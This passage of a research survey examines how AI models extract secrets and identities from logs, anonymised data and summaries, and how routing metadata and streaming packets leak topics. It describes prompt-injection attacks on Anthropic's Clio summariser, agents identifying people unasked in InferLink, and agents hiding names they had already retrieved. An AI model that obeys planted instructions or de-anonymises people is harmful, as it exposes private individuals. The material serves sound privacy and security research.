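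A reader can use version numbers to find known flaws, because public databases list which flaws affect which versions. JFrog's *Don't Let Prometheus Steal Your Fire* (2021) includes a sample metrics page with the line `go_info{version="go1.16.7"} 1`, which gives the version of the Go programming language the program uses. Bitsight lists version numbers for practically all the node exporters it counts. A reader who sees that a company runs Prometheus 3.11.2 can look up the client-secret flaw and check whether the configuration page is open. The version number shows only that a flaw is possible, because the company may not use the affected feature.

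Access rules show which programs can reach which data. Suppose the clinic's configuration lets the booking program connect to `bookings-db.internal` on port 3306, and lets the reminder program read every password in the system. MySQL usually uses port 3306, so the first rule suggests the type of database even without the backup command. The second rule suggests that the reminder program would be an intruder's best first target, even though texting patients sounds less important than storing bookings.

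Error messages can reveal whether something, such as a user account, exists. The line `Invalid user webmaster from 173.234.31.186` in the public logs shows that the server has no account called `webmaster`. A wrong password for a real account produces a different message, so a reader can tell which of the attempted names belong to real accounts. A login program that records unrecognised names will also record a password that someone types into the name box by mistake.

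Failed actions can be as informative as successful ones. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, 181 of the 347 simulated attacks failed because a file or a permission was missing. Their best locally run model included the right attack type in its five suggestions for 68.5% of the failed attacks and 64.5% of the successful ones. It was much worse at identifying the exact variant of a failed attack, which often depends on the later steps.

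### How well general-purpose models read raw records

There seems to be no published test of whether a general-purpose model can find passwords, map the network or work out facts about the business from a company's raw logs or configuration files. This is a serious gap, because such a test would provide the most direct evidence of what these models can extract. The review by Ma and colleagues, which covers research up to November 2025, includes seven tasks, none of which is about finding secrets. In the closest experiments, models investigate attacks.

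*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five models on audit logs from Linux and Windows machines, which record the programs that ran, the files they opened and the connections they made. The 51 test cases came from staged attacks and from ordinary activity. In some, the model had to identify a stolen file and when it was stolen. In others, it had to find connections that an intruder could use to control another machine, or decide whether an alert was real.

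The results below combine both sources of test cases and are for logs that the researchers had condensed into one line per action.

| Model | Stolen files found (of 7) | False reports of theft | Connections found (of 24) | False connections | Attacks recognised (of 10) | False alarms (of 166 harmless log sections) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 12 |
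| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 37 | 11 | 45 | 10 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 18 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 133 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 5 | 5 | 19 | 10 | 24 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all 10 attacks but raised 134 false alarms. That is only slightly better than a program that called everything an attack, which would also recognise all 10 and raise 166 false alarms. GPT-5 did much better on stolen files, naming all seven with three false reports. But it found only 2 of the 24 connections between machines, and finding these is the task closest to working out a network's layout.

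The models could also read unprocessed logs. In Linux logs, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each identified all four stolen files, and GPT-5 identified three. Each model also made two to six false reports. Anand and colleagues didn't test the models on unprocessed Windows logs, which can run to more than a million lines for a few minutes of activity.

The numbers are small. The test was easier than real work in that the researchers had already picked out the few minutes that mattered, but harder in that each model saw the log in separate pieces, usually 400 lines at a time, and couldn't connect clues across pieces. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so these scores shouldn't be taken as the limit of what a model can find.

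In the kernel-telemetry experiment, Lupinacci and colleagues asked models to identify the type of attack, as classified in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, and allowed five suggestions per case. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, included the right type in 90.9% of cases. The best of seven models that the team ran on its own machines, to avoid sending telemetry to an outside company, did so in 66.6%. The simulated attacks came from a public library that the models may have seen in training, so a model could have recognised some of the commands even though the researchers hid the labels that would have given the answer away.

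Both scores are based on short summaries of which program started which other program and with what command. The researchers had made these from raw logs that averaged more than 62,000 lines per attack. When they gave the best local model the raw logs, 57% of the cases were too long for the 32,000 tokens it could take in, and it got only 16.4% of all cases right. They didn't repeat this with Claude Sonnet 5, which can take in about 30 times as much text. The result shows that a model with a small token limit needs the logs summarized first, and a thief could write a program to do that.

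The most closely related tests for finding passwords and keys use source code. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) uses language models to turn pieces of code into numbers, which a separate classifier uses to detect passwords. Passwords may be harder to detect in logs, because logs often lack the surrounding code that shows what a string of characters is for. But an AI agent may receive a password without looking for one. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when a program prints a password while an agent is reading its output, the password becomes part of the text the model works from.

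Researchers have also used a language model to find private data in logs. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about attacks by querying a database of security logs. Before the logs were released, a language model was given five values from each column and asked whether the column contained personal information. Experts reviewed the model's answers, and the paper treated the reviewed list as correct. This shows that a model can help find private data, but it doesn't provide an independent error rate.

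Most tests of AI models on configuration files measure how well they find mistakes. *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing* (2026) applies versions of Llama 3 to public Kubernetes configuration files. The best model reported far more faults than existing rule-based tools, but the comparison counts every reported fault, so false alarms would also raise a model's score. Llama 3 was good at spotting clear errors in a file's structure but weaker on access rules and network behaviour, which are probably what an intruder would most want to understand.

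*Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) sets a different task, in which a model must repair a faulty file with no other information. The repair counts as a success if the new file has a valid format and the checking tools no longer report a fault. A model could pass by deleting the faulty setting, without inferring how an intruder could have used it.

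## Can models recover private facts after names are removed or data is summarised?

Organisations that share records about people often remove the names first or publish only a summary. Two releases in 2006 showed that removing names can fail to hide people's identities. AOL published the web searches of about 650,000 people with a number in place of each name, and New York Times reporters identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Netflix published film ratings from about 480,000 subscribers, also with numbers in place of names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that anyone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their rough dates could usually find that person's full record.

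Both re-identifications took skilled work. The reporters had to read through the searches and follow up the clues. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed a scoring method specifically for this kind of data. It compared the known ratings with every record, gave more weight to films that few people had rated, and allowed for small errors in stars and dates. It accepted the best match only if that match scored well above the second best. Few people could do this and fewer had a reason to, so removing names protected most data well enough in practice.

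### Film ratings and web searches

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave the same two problems to AI agents. For the first, they drew 1,000 Netflix users at random and took two to eight ratings from one of them to represent what an attacker already knew. They then changed about half of those ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agent had to find the matching record among the 1,000. It could open files and run code but not use the web, and it had plain-language instructions to compare films, star ratings, dates and overall patterns.

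The table shows the share of users linked correctly. The agents' figures are averages over three draws of 1,000 users. The classical method is Narayanan and Shmatikov's, run with two settings for how far dates may differ.

| Ratings known | Classical, 14 days | Classical, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
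| 6 | 96.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

The 21-day setting is the fairer comparison because the dates could be wrong by that much. With two ratings, GPT-5 beat the classical method by 19 points. Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method, and its results varied widely between draws. Ko and colleagues examined the failures and found that Claude often failed to narrow several plausible candidates to one, while GPT-5 used small differences in dates and stars to choose between them. With four or more ratings, the methods are within a few points of each other.

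The agents' main advantage is therefore that they need much less expert preparation. Someone with no knowledge of the scoring method could have written their instructions, although the instructions did say what to compare. The task was also smaller than the original, since picking one record out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, compared with about 19 for one out of 480,000.

Ko and colleagues had no list of candidates to match against the AOL searches. They first used a model to discard histories in which people had searched for their own names. From the rest, they chose 40 with repeated searches for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini agent with web access read each history, worked out a rough profile and looked for public pages that fitted it. It proposed 10 identities that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Some of these people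 had searched for business domains or licences that also appeared in public registers. Others had an unusual combination of profession and local institutions, or had looked up the title of a project or competition.

The researchers had picked promising histories, so these 10 cases don't mean that a quarter of AOL's users are identifiable. They also had no record of the users' true identities to check against, so a confirmed identity is one that fits the searches and the public record well. But each match links a particular person to every search in the history about an illness, a lawsuit or a debt.

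Chatbot conversations revealed less about who the users were. Ko and colleagues masked the names, e-mail addresses and file paths in 30 conversations that a model had selected as relevant to privacy. The agent identified one person, from a research group with at most 12 possible users. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group.

### Links that nobody asked for

An agent may also identify people while doing another task. Ko and colleagues built the InferLink test to measure how often this happens. Each case has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which hold rare values that can single someone out.

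In one case, one table holds a shop's purchases and the other holds its anonymous product reviews. One user makes an ordinary request, asking whether customers who write reviews spend more. A second asks the agent to find any customer who appears in both tables, and a third asks it to find customer CUST-2847 among the anonymous reviewers. The researchers tried each kind of request on 60 pairs of tables and counted a link if the agent identified the right person at any point.

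| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find this customer | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Picking a pair of rows at random would be right 1% of the time, or 10% if the customer is already known. All three models did far better than chance when asked to identify someone, and they seldom refused. Claude 4.5 also identified someone in 77% of the cases where the user had asked only for an analysis. A company could therefore remove the names from a table, ask a harmless question about it, and receive an identification along with the answer.

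The researchers then added a standing instruction not to link the two tables. The linking rate fell to 7% or less for the first two kinds of request, and to between 2% and 20% when the user named a customer. The instruction also made the agents less useful. When the user named a customer, Claude's task completion score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Part of that drop was intended, because the instruction told the agent to refuse such requests. Scores for ordinary analysis fell by 0.05 to 0.10, which is a better measure of the lost usefulness.

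All the models in InferLink date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores may understate what current models can link. The scores also don't show how readily current models refuse.

### Matching accounts among thousands of candidates

Film ratings and tables are already in a form that a program can compare, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) started from ordinary online posts. The main test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts. The researchers then tried to match each LinkedIn profile to its owner's account among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts.

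The method has four steps. First, a language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner. Next, another model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a program picks the 100 accounts closest to the LinkedIn profile. A third model then chooses one of the 100 or none. Finally, GPT-5.2 checks the chosen pair and gives a confidence score, and the attacker keeps only matches that score above a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer but more reliable matches.

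Lermen and colleagues ran versions of this method on two other collections. In one, they separated each Reddit user's posts in a large film forum from their posts about films in several smaller forums. In the other, they split each user's posts into an earlier and a later set, a year apart. The table shows the share of people matched correctly when the threshold is strict enough that 99% of reported matches are right.

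| Match | Candidates | Adapted Netflix method | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit user across film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit user across a year's gap | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The reasoning steps accounted for most of the method's success in the first test. Taking the closest embedding alone would have matched 4.4% of people at the same precision. The score for film forums was low partly because nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both halves. At 90% precision, the method matched 3.1% of users with one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

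At 90% precision, the share of LinkedIn users matched fell only slowly as the pool of candidates grew, from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Extending that trend gives about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested the method at that size.

Every person in these tests had a matching account in the collection. A real attacker will often search for people who don't, and any match reported for them is false. Lermen and colleagues therefore added 5,000 Reddit profiles with no matching account. They calculated that even if only 1 profile in 10,000 had a matching account, the attack could find at least 9% of those accounts at 90% precision.

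The experiment shows that the attack makes few false matches, but 5,000 profiles are too few to support that calculation, which assumes that almost no profile has a counterpart. At such a low base rate, the attack would reach 90% precision only if it wrongly matched no more than about one in a million of the profiles without a counterpart. One false match among 5,000 would be 200 times that rate, so the attack must have made none at the threshold used. But if the true rate were 1 in 5,000, a test of this size would still show no false matches more than a third of the time, and precision at that low base rate would be only about 4%.

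The people in the first test had also linked their own accounts, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues accept that their success rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for people who try to stay anonymous.

### Removing more than the names

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models and several ways of disguising a text. They generated 822 interviews about work, based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to public pages about themselves. Each interview included some facts from those pages but not the person's name. The five best of fifteen model set-ups, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Kimi K3, named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

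Web search helped every model that the researchers tested both with and without it. But three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people without it, using what they had learned in training, so blocking web access would not have protected those people.

Wen and Li compared ways of disguising interviews by measuring how often twelve model set-ups could still name the person. They used 143 interviews that at least one model set-up had already identified.

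| Disguise | Average share named |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities, such as places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask them and reword the text | 45.9% |
| Cut the passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 34.2% |

Masking is the usual method, but it worked least well. In 85.3% of the interviews that were identifiable before masking, at least one set-up still named the person afterwards. The share of all 822 interviews would be lower. The masking software looks for names, but a role, a project and a span of years can also identify someone. False details worked better, although some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

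Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy reduced the average to 21.6%, but someone who wants to identify people can leave that instruction out. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the agent had already retrieved the name during its search. Anyone who read only the answer would think the person was still anonymous, but the agent's search records would show the identity.

### The price of an identification

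Lermen and colleagues also tested agents that searched the open web to identify people from summaries of their posts, at a direct cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agents correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users and got 25 wrong. They also tried to identify 33 scientists whose interviews Anthropic had published with names and other details removed. Lermen and colleagues judged that the agents named 9 correctly and 2 wrongly.

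In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) used AI agents to identify people from the kind of location records that data brokers buy from phone apps. The agents named 18 of 43 volunteers, at an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes each. At that price, an attempt on every phone in a company of 20,000 employees would cost about $45,000. The attempts can run in parallel and without supervision.

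Someone who already has a name can get a detailed profile for a similar amount. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the names and employers of 30 consenting computer scientists. They report more than 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3, but only GPT-4o, among the models in their results, achieved both that accuracy and that speed. It took about 5 minutes and found 70 facts per person, 92% of them correct, but it refused 30% of the requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused only 3% and found 96 facts per person with similar accuracy, but took 21 minutes.

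Human experts in the same study took 18 minutes per person and found 15 facts, all correct. An agent therefore isn't always faster than a person, and it makes more mistakes. But it saves skilled labour, which used to limit how many people anyone would try to identify.

### Whether summaries hide individuals

A text can reveal a private fact without stating it, so a summary may be less safe than it seems, even though it needn't describe any one person as a record without names does. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that know private facts about a user and answer messages on the user's behalf. An assistant booking a hotel for someone with diabetes might never mention the illness but ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast.

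When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet-5.5 and Gemini-3.8-Flash stated the sensitive fact in fewer than 1% of cases, but a second model could still infer it from their replies in 16% to 25% of cases. Huang and colleagues calculated that range after subtracting the correct guesses the second model made when the assistant didn't know the fact. The test made inference easier by giving the second model five replies per case and three guesses for each.

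The best-documented system for summarising private records at scale is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (2024) compares its purpose to that of Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing anyone's searches. Clio has four main stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short note on it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out personal details.
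2. A program groups notes with similar meanings and drops any group with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample of notes from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and the system discards those graded 1 or 2.

No stage guarantees privacy. The design relies on the later stages catching what the earlier ones miss.

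In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. Their attacker tries to learn which disease a particular person discussed with the assistant. The attacker already knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, has a list of 47 possible diseases, and can read the published summaries. The attacker can also open accounts and hold conversations that Clio will process. The attacker makes these conversations resemble the target's so that Clio groups them together, and hides instructions in them that lead Clio's models to keep details they should remove. If the smallest permitted group is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations, and the target's conversation brings the group to 50.

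For ethical reasons, the researchers targeted 100 invented medical conversations, each mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. They ran Clio with four families of models. In the table, a confident answer is one that the attacker read from a summary rather than guessed.

| Models running Clio | Notes that still contained the disease | Confident answers | Confident answers that were right |
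|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 73% | 65% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 51% | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 39% | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 49% | 17% | 100% |

The Claude figure of 17% is a better guide to the real system than the paper's headline figure of 65%, which is for Qwen, because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. If the attacker guessed whenever the summaries contained no answer, the score with Claude was 34%, compared with 22% for guessing from age, gender and symptom alone.

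The attack also weakened as Clio processed more conversations. With Claude and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets given a confident answer fell from 26% among 1,000 conversations to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The confident answers were still all correct, but at 100,000 conversations there were only two of them, from 100 targets. The tests always included the target's conversation. A real attacker often couldn't be sure of that, and a summary might describe someone else of the same age and gender with the same symptoms.

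Annamalai and colleagues tested the grading stage separately. They gave the grader 163 summaries from which the attack had confidently extracted a disease. It rejected none of them and gave the top mark to more than half. Its stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names, that age and gender were common information, and that the symptoms were generic. Each point is reasonable on its own, but the attacker used these details together as quasi-identifiers to recognise the target.

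Differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise, protected the data better. In a similar system that used it with a weak privacy setting, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right. But the noise makes the summaries less useful, which is one reason companies still rely on filters.

### Anthropic's reply and the outside audit

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publishing. They say Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible this kind of attack was, and described measures it was considering, such as better filtering and tighter access to Clio.

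In August 2026 Anthropic widened outside researchers' access to data on Claude use. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only grouped results, which Anthropic also published.

Before publication, Anthropic asked a security group at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the summaries. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the group had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits and didn't identify anyone. The group linked one summary to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic didn't count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum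 group size substantially.

The audit tested what an outsider could learn by reading the published summaries, but did not cover an attacker who plants conversations. Anthropic judged that attack possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an outsider wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what the study would examine. The planted conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling and get past staff, who read every summary.

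Sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study samples 1 conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needs 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 49,000. The target's conversation would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, however many the attacker planted.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers who design a study, or people they know, could learn its details in advance, and that malicious users already run very large numbers of conversations. Their reply weakens the argument from secrecy more than the argument from sampling. For now, the number of conversations and the small chance of selection seem to be the main protections for individuals in Clio's data, because the experiment shows that the models meant to filter out private details can miss them. A company that summarised all of its few thousand support conversations would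 have the same filters without either protection.

### From ratings, searches and conversations to machine logs

None of these experiments used a company's operational telemetry, so applying their results to machine logs takes some inference. The Netflix test is the closest in form, because a film rating is a coded event with a value and a date, much like a line in a login record. Two blurred events were often enough to pick out one person in 1,000, and an employee's logins over a year would supply hundreds with exact times.

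However, the Netflix attacker had a second record of the same events. For logins, that might be a staff calendar, a list of door-badge entries or a colleague's memory of who was working late. People inside a company can often get such records, which are usually unavailable to outsiders. Removing names from logs therefore protects less against employees and their AI agents than against a thief who has only the logs.

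One set of InferLink cases is similar to this situation. The tables shared details such as when people started work and when they entered restricted areas. When asked to find anyone who appeared in both tables, GPT-5 succeeded in 90% of these cases and Claude 4.5 in 85%. Even during ordinary analysis, GPT-5 made the link in 25% of cases and Claude 4.5 in 70%. But each table had only ten invented people, and a real company's logs would contain many more people with similar habits.

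The results for searches and interviews carry over less well to logs, because agents identified those people by finding public pages that described the same job or project. Searching the web for a subnet and a software build number turns up little. Many logs are more exposed because they contain words. File paths, for example, can include the name of a project or client.

Numbers alone can be enough to identify someone if a public source uses the same numbers. Thees and colleagues gave their agents three weeks of simulated coordinates and times for each phone, based on the volunteers' real homes and workplaces. An agent found where the phone was at night, converted the location to an address, and checked a Swiss government register to see whether one household or several lived there. It then searched directories for the residents and compared them with staff at the likely workplace.

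The agents returned 19 names, 18 of them correct. The researchers had judged from their own web searches that 25 of the 43 volunteers were identifiable, and people listed in a public residential directory were easier to find. A 2007 study had named about 5% of drivers by looking up their home addresses in a telephone directory. Most telemetry has no equivalent of a home address. An internal machine number identifies a person only to someone who can open the company's equipment list.

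The attack on Clio may be easier to adapt to logs, because outsiders write part of many logs. The access log for the clinic's website records the page address each visitor requests and the name their browser reports, and the visitor can choose both. If the clinic used a language model to summarise that log, a visitor could plant instructions for the model without opening an account. The visitor would still need to see the summary, so a summary for the clinic's own engineers would be safer than one on a public status page.

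Secrets in logs could leak in the same way. Annamalai and colleagues adapted their attack to 100 invented requests for programming help, each containing an access key. With Claude running Clio, they recovered the key in 56 cases. Every request had asked the assistant to keep the key exactly as written, which probably helped the key survive the first stage. In the other 44 cases, the first model left the key out of its note, so the later stages never received it.

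## What do records of AI conversations reveal when the text is left out?

A company can keep the text of AI conversations out of its records altogether, instead of masking names or publishing summaries. The records then contain only metadata, such as who sent each request, when, to which model, and how long the request and the answer were. Someone who reads the logs or bills of the gateway that passes staff requests to AI models can still learn something about the subject of a conversation. So can someone who watches the encrypted traffic between a user and an AI service, as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi can.

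### Why the choice of model depends on the request

Strong AI models cost far more per request than weak ones, so many companies use a router, a program that picks a model for each request. A typical router reads the request, estimates how likely the strong model is to give the better answer, and uses that model if the estimate is above a threshold. Otherwise it uses the cheaper model. If the router sends most medical questions to the cheaper model, a log line that names that model is weak evidence of a medical question. A domain router sorts requests by subject, such as health or law, and picks the model accordingly, so the model's name can reveal the subject directly.

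In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Chen (2026) surveyed what eleven gateways, routers and cloud platforms log. At least six can record the model, time and caller for each request without storing any of the text. Two of them, OpenRouter and LiteLLM, do this by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation can also see the model, cost and timing of other members' requests.

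These records can also outlast the text. Helicone's self-hosted software sets requests and answers to expire after three months but sets no expiry for the metadata, and LiteLLM by default never deletes its spending logs. An employer could therefore hold years of records of how staff's requests were routed, even if the staff thought that switching off content logging protected them.

### What one routing decision reveals

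Chen ran three openly available routers on 1.7 million real requests from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. Two of them, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, balance cost against quality, and the third is a domain router. For the first two, Chen set the threshold so that half of the ordinary requests reached the strong model, then measured how often sensitive requests reached it.

Sensitive requests differ from others in length, and many gateways log token counts, so someone reading the logs could learn something from length alone. To isolate the effect of routing, Chen divided each sensitive group into ten length bands and compared the requests in each band with ordinary requests of similar length. The table shows the difference in percentage points. For example, RouteLLM sent harassment requests to the strong model 32 points less often than comparable ordinary requests.

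| Subject | RouteLLM, all requests | RouteLLM, repeats removed | notdiamond-0001, all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 |
| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 |
| Medical | −33 | −31 | −15 |
| Sexual | +10 | – | −5 |
| Violence | +7 | – | −5 |

The two routers treat sexual and violent requests in opposite ways, so a reader can infer little from the model's name without knowing which router the company uses.

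Chen had registered the main predictions in advance, and RouteLLM's results for harassment and self-harm met them. People often post the same prompts to public chatbots, though, and 61% of the harassment requests in the confirming data repeated a prompt from the earlier data. Chen removed those repeats afterwards, and the remaining gaps of 19 points still passed the 10-point threshold. The self-harm gap for notdiamond-0001 shrank to 3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

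The medical results are only exploratory. Language models classified the requests, and 70% to 75% of those they labelled medical were medical, below the 85% that Chen had required. For WildChat, the reference labels used to check the models' labels also came from an AI assistant.

Chen used RouterBench, a set of questions with known answers and prices, to test whether routers had a good reason to treat these subjects differently, such as the strong model helping less with them. Both routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the strong model 13 to 42 points less often than other questions. An ideal router, given advance information on where the strong model would do better, had gaps of only 1 to 11 points. RouteLLM's answers were also 1.3 points less accurate than answers from models chosen at random on the same budget, so on this benchmark its choices leaked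 information about the subject without improving the answers.

With a single yes-or-no decision, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". RouteLLM sent 19% of WildChat's medical requests and 50% of ordinary ones to the strong model, so one routing decision distinguishes the two groups with an AUC of about 0.65.

A reader who already has the token count learns less from the routing decision. Adding the routing decision raised the AUC by 0.11 for medical requests and by about 0.05 for self-harm. It added only about 0.01 for harassment and sexual requests, because length alone already gave AUCs of 0.78 and 0.75. Deleting the model's name from the log would do little to hide harassment and sexual requests if the token counts stayed.

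### What twenty decisions reveal about a person

An employer may be more interested in which employees often ask about an illness than in any single request. WildChat identifies users by a scrambled network address, so Chen could test whether routing records reveal who often asks medical questions. The test compared people for whom at least a fifth of requests were medical with people who had asked no medical questions. The attacker learned each group's routing rates from half of the users, then scored the other half by how many of their first 20 requests had gone to the strong model.

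RouteLLM gave an AUC of 0.71, below the 0.75 that Chen had set in advance as the threshold for success. Notdiamond-0001 gave 0.66, and message length alone gave 0.54. The domain router, whose decision was whether it labelled a request as health, gave 0.92. That figure is an upper estimate, because the router's labels had helped select the messages that the language models checked. All these results are also exploratory, since they use the same medical labels.

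Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees frequently ask medical questions, and the employer lists the 100 people whose routing looks most medical. A list drawn at random would include about 5 of the 50. If the scores follow bell curves, the list would include about 14 of them at RouteLLM's AUC of 0.71 and about 35 at an AUC of 0.92. About 86 of the people on the RouteLLM list would not be frequent askers, but a frequent asker would be about three times as likely as anyone else to be on it.

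With RouteLLM, the AUC rose only from 0.71 after 20 requests to 0.74 after 50. If only the subject affected routing, it would have risen from 0.83 to 0.90. But users differ in how often the router picks the strong model for them, even among those who never ask about health, and these differences are stable, so a longer record doesn't average them away.

The attacker needed only a total, like the one a bill might list for each employee. In a second test on slightly different groups, the total gave an AUC of 0.72 and the full sequence of decisions gave 0.74. A finance department could therefore learn nearly as much from bills alone as an administrator could from the logs.

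### Hiding the router's choices

The most direct defence is parity. Within each length band, the router sends the strong model the same share of medical requests as of other requests, still choosing those with the highest scores in each group. Chen tested parity and several alternatives on RouteLLM's treatment of medical requests.

| Defence | Gap per request, in points | AUC from a bill after 20 requests | AUC from a full log after 20 requests |
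|---|---|---|---|
| None | −33 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Same model for a whole conversation | −32 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Each user's strong requests kept within two of half | −13 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Parity, with a cheap classifier | −15 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Parity, with perfect labels | 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Same model for each user | −20 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Exactly half of each user's requests to the strong model | −5 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

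Parity removed the gap when the router knew exactly which requests were medical. In a later analysis on RouterBench, parity changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points and lowered costs by 2% to 4%, but gaps of up to 6 points remained. A real router would have to use a classifier to recognise medical requests, and a cheap classifier left nearly half of the gap. Even with perfect labels, the AUC for users stayed above 0.5.

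Parity also has to apply to each subject separately. When Chen treated all the sensitive subjects on RouterBench as one group, the group looked balanced overall, but RouteLLM's medical questions went from 24 points below other questions to 14 points above, while psychology stayed 14 points below.

Limits on each user's total failed for a different reason. Under the tightest limit, which kept the count no more than one away from half, 60.5% of users who often asked medical questions ended at the lower limit, compared with 34.4% of those who never asked any. Chen's main candidate defence, chosen in advance, combined cheap parity with a limit of two and missed all four of its targets.

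Sending exactly one of each pair of a user's requests to the strong model hides the total completely after any even number of requests, but it leaves the router's first choice in each pair unchanged. If the first request goes to the strong model, the second must go to the cheap model, whatever it is about. A log of 20 requests therefore contains ten of the router's original decisions, in the odd positions. An attacker who used only those reached an AUC of 0.73, about the same as with no defence. Chen added both this defence and the attack on it after seeing earlier results.

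The routers in these tests are small open models. Not Diamond told Chen that notdiamond-0001 hasn't been actively developed for several years, and Chen hasn't yet measured a hosted commercial router. The size of the leak at a given company is therefore uncertain.

### What token counts reveal about a provider

Token counts can expose a provider's secrets as well as its customers'. Companies that sell access to AI models often add a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer doesn't see. They also charge by the token, so each answer comes with a count of input tokens. A customer who knows how many tokens they sent can subtract that number from the count to estimate the length of the hidden prompt.

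In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent short fixed messages to 75 openly available models offered through OpenRouter and compared each reported count with the count that the model's official message format should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the models. That figure includes counts that were too low or that changed between identical calls, so it isn't the share of models with hidden instructions.

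Nine models had a constant surplus of tokens, which is better evidence of added text. Llama 3.2 3B had 25 extra tokens, Mixtral 8x22B had 12, and two others had 6 and 7. The remaining five had just one, which is too short for a substantive instruction. The count reveals the length of the added text but not its content. A customer who repeated the test every day could also notice when a provider changed the length of its hidden prompt.

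### How streaming turns words into packet sizes

The second observer has no access to the gateway but can record encrypted traffic. AI services normally stream their answers, sending words as the model produces them so that the user doesn't have to wait. This creates a side channel in four steps:

1. The model produces one token at a time, and the service sends each token, or a few together, almost immediately.
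2. The server puts the token into a message with a fixed amount of other data around it. On DeepSeek's website this was 102 bytes.
3. Encryption scrambles the message but adds only a constant number of bytes, so a longer token still makes a longer packet.
4. The observer notes each packet's size and arrival time and subtracts the fixed part. A 107-byte packet from DeepSeek's website would contain a token of five characters.

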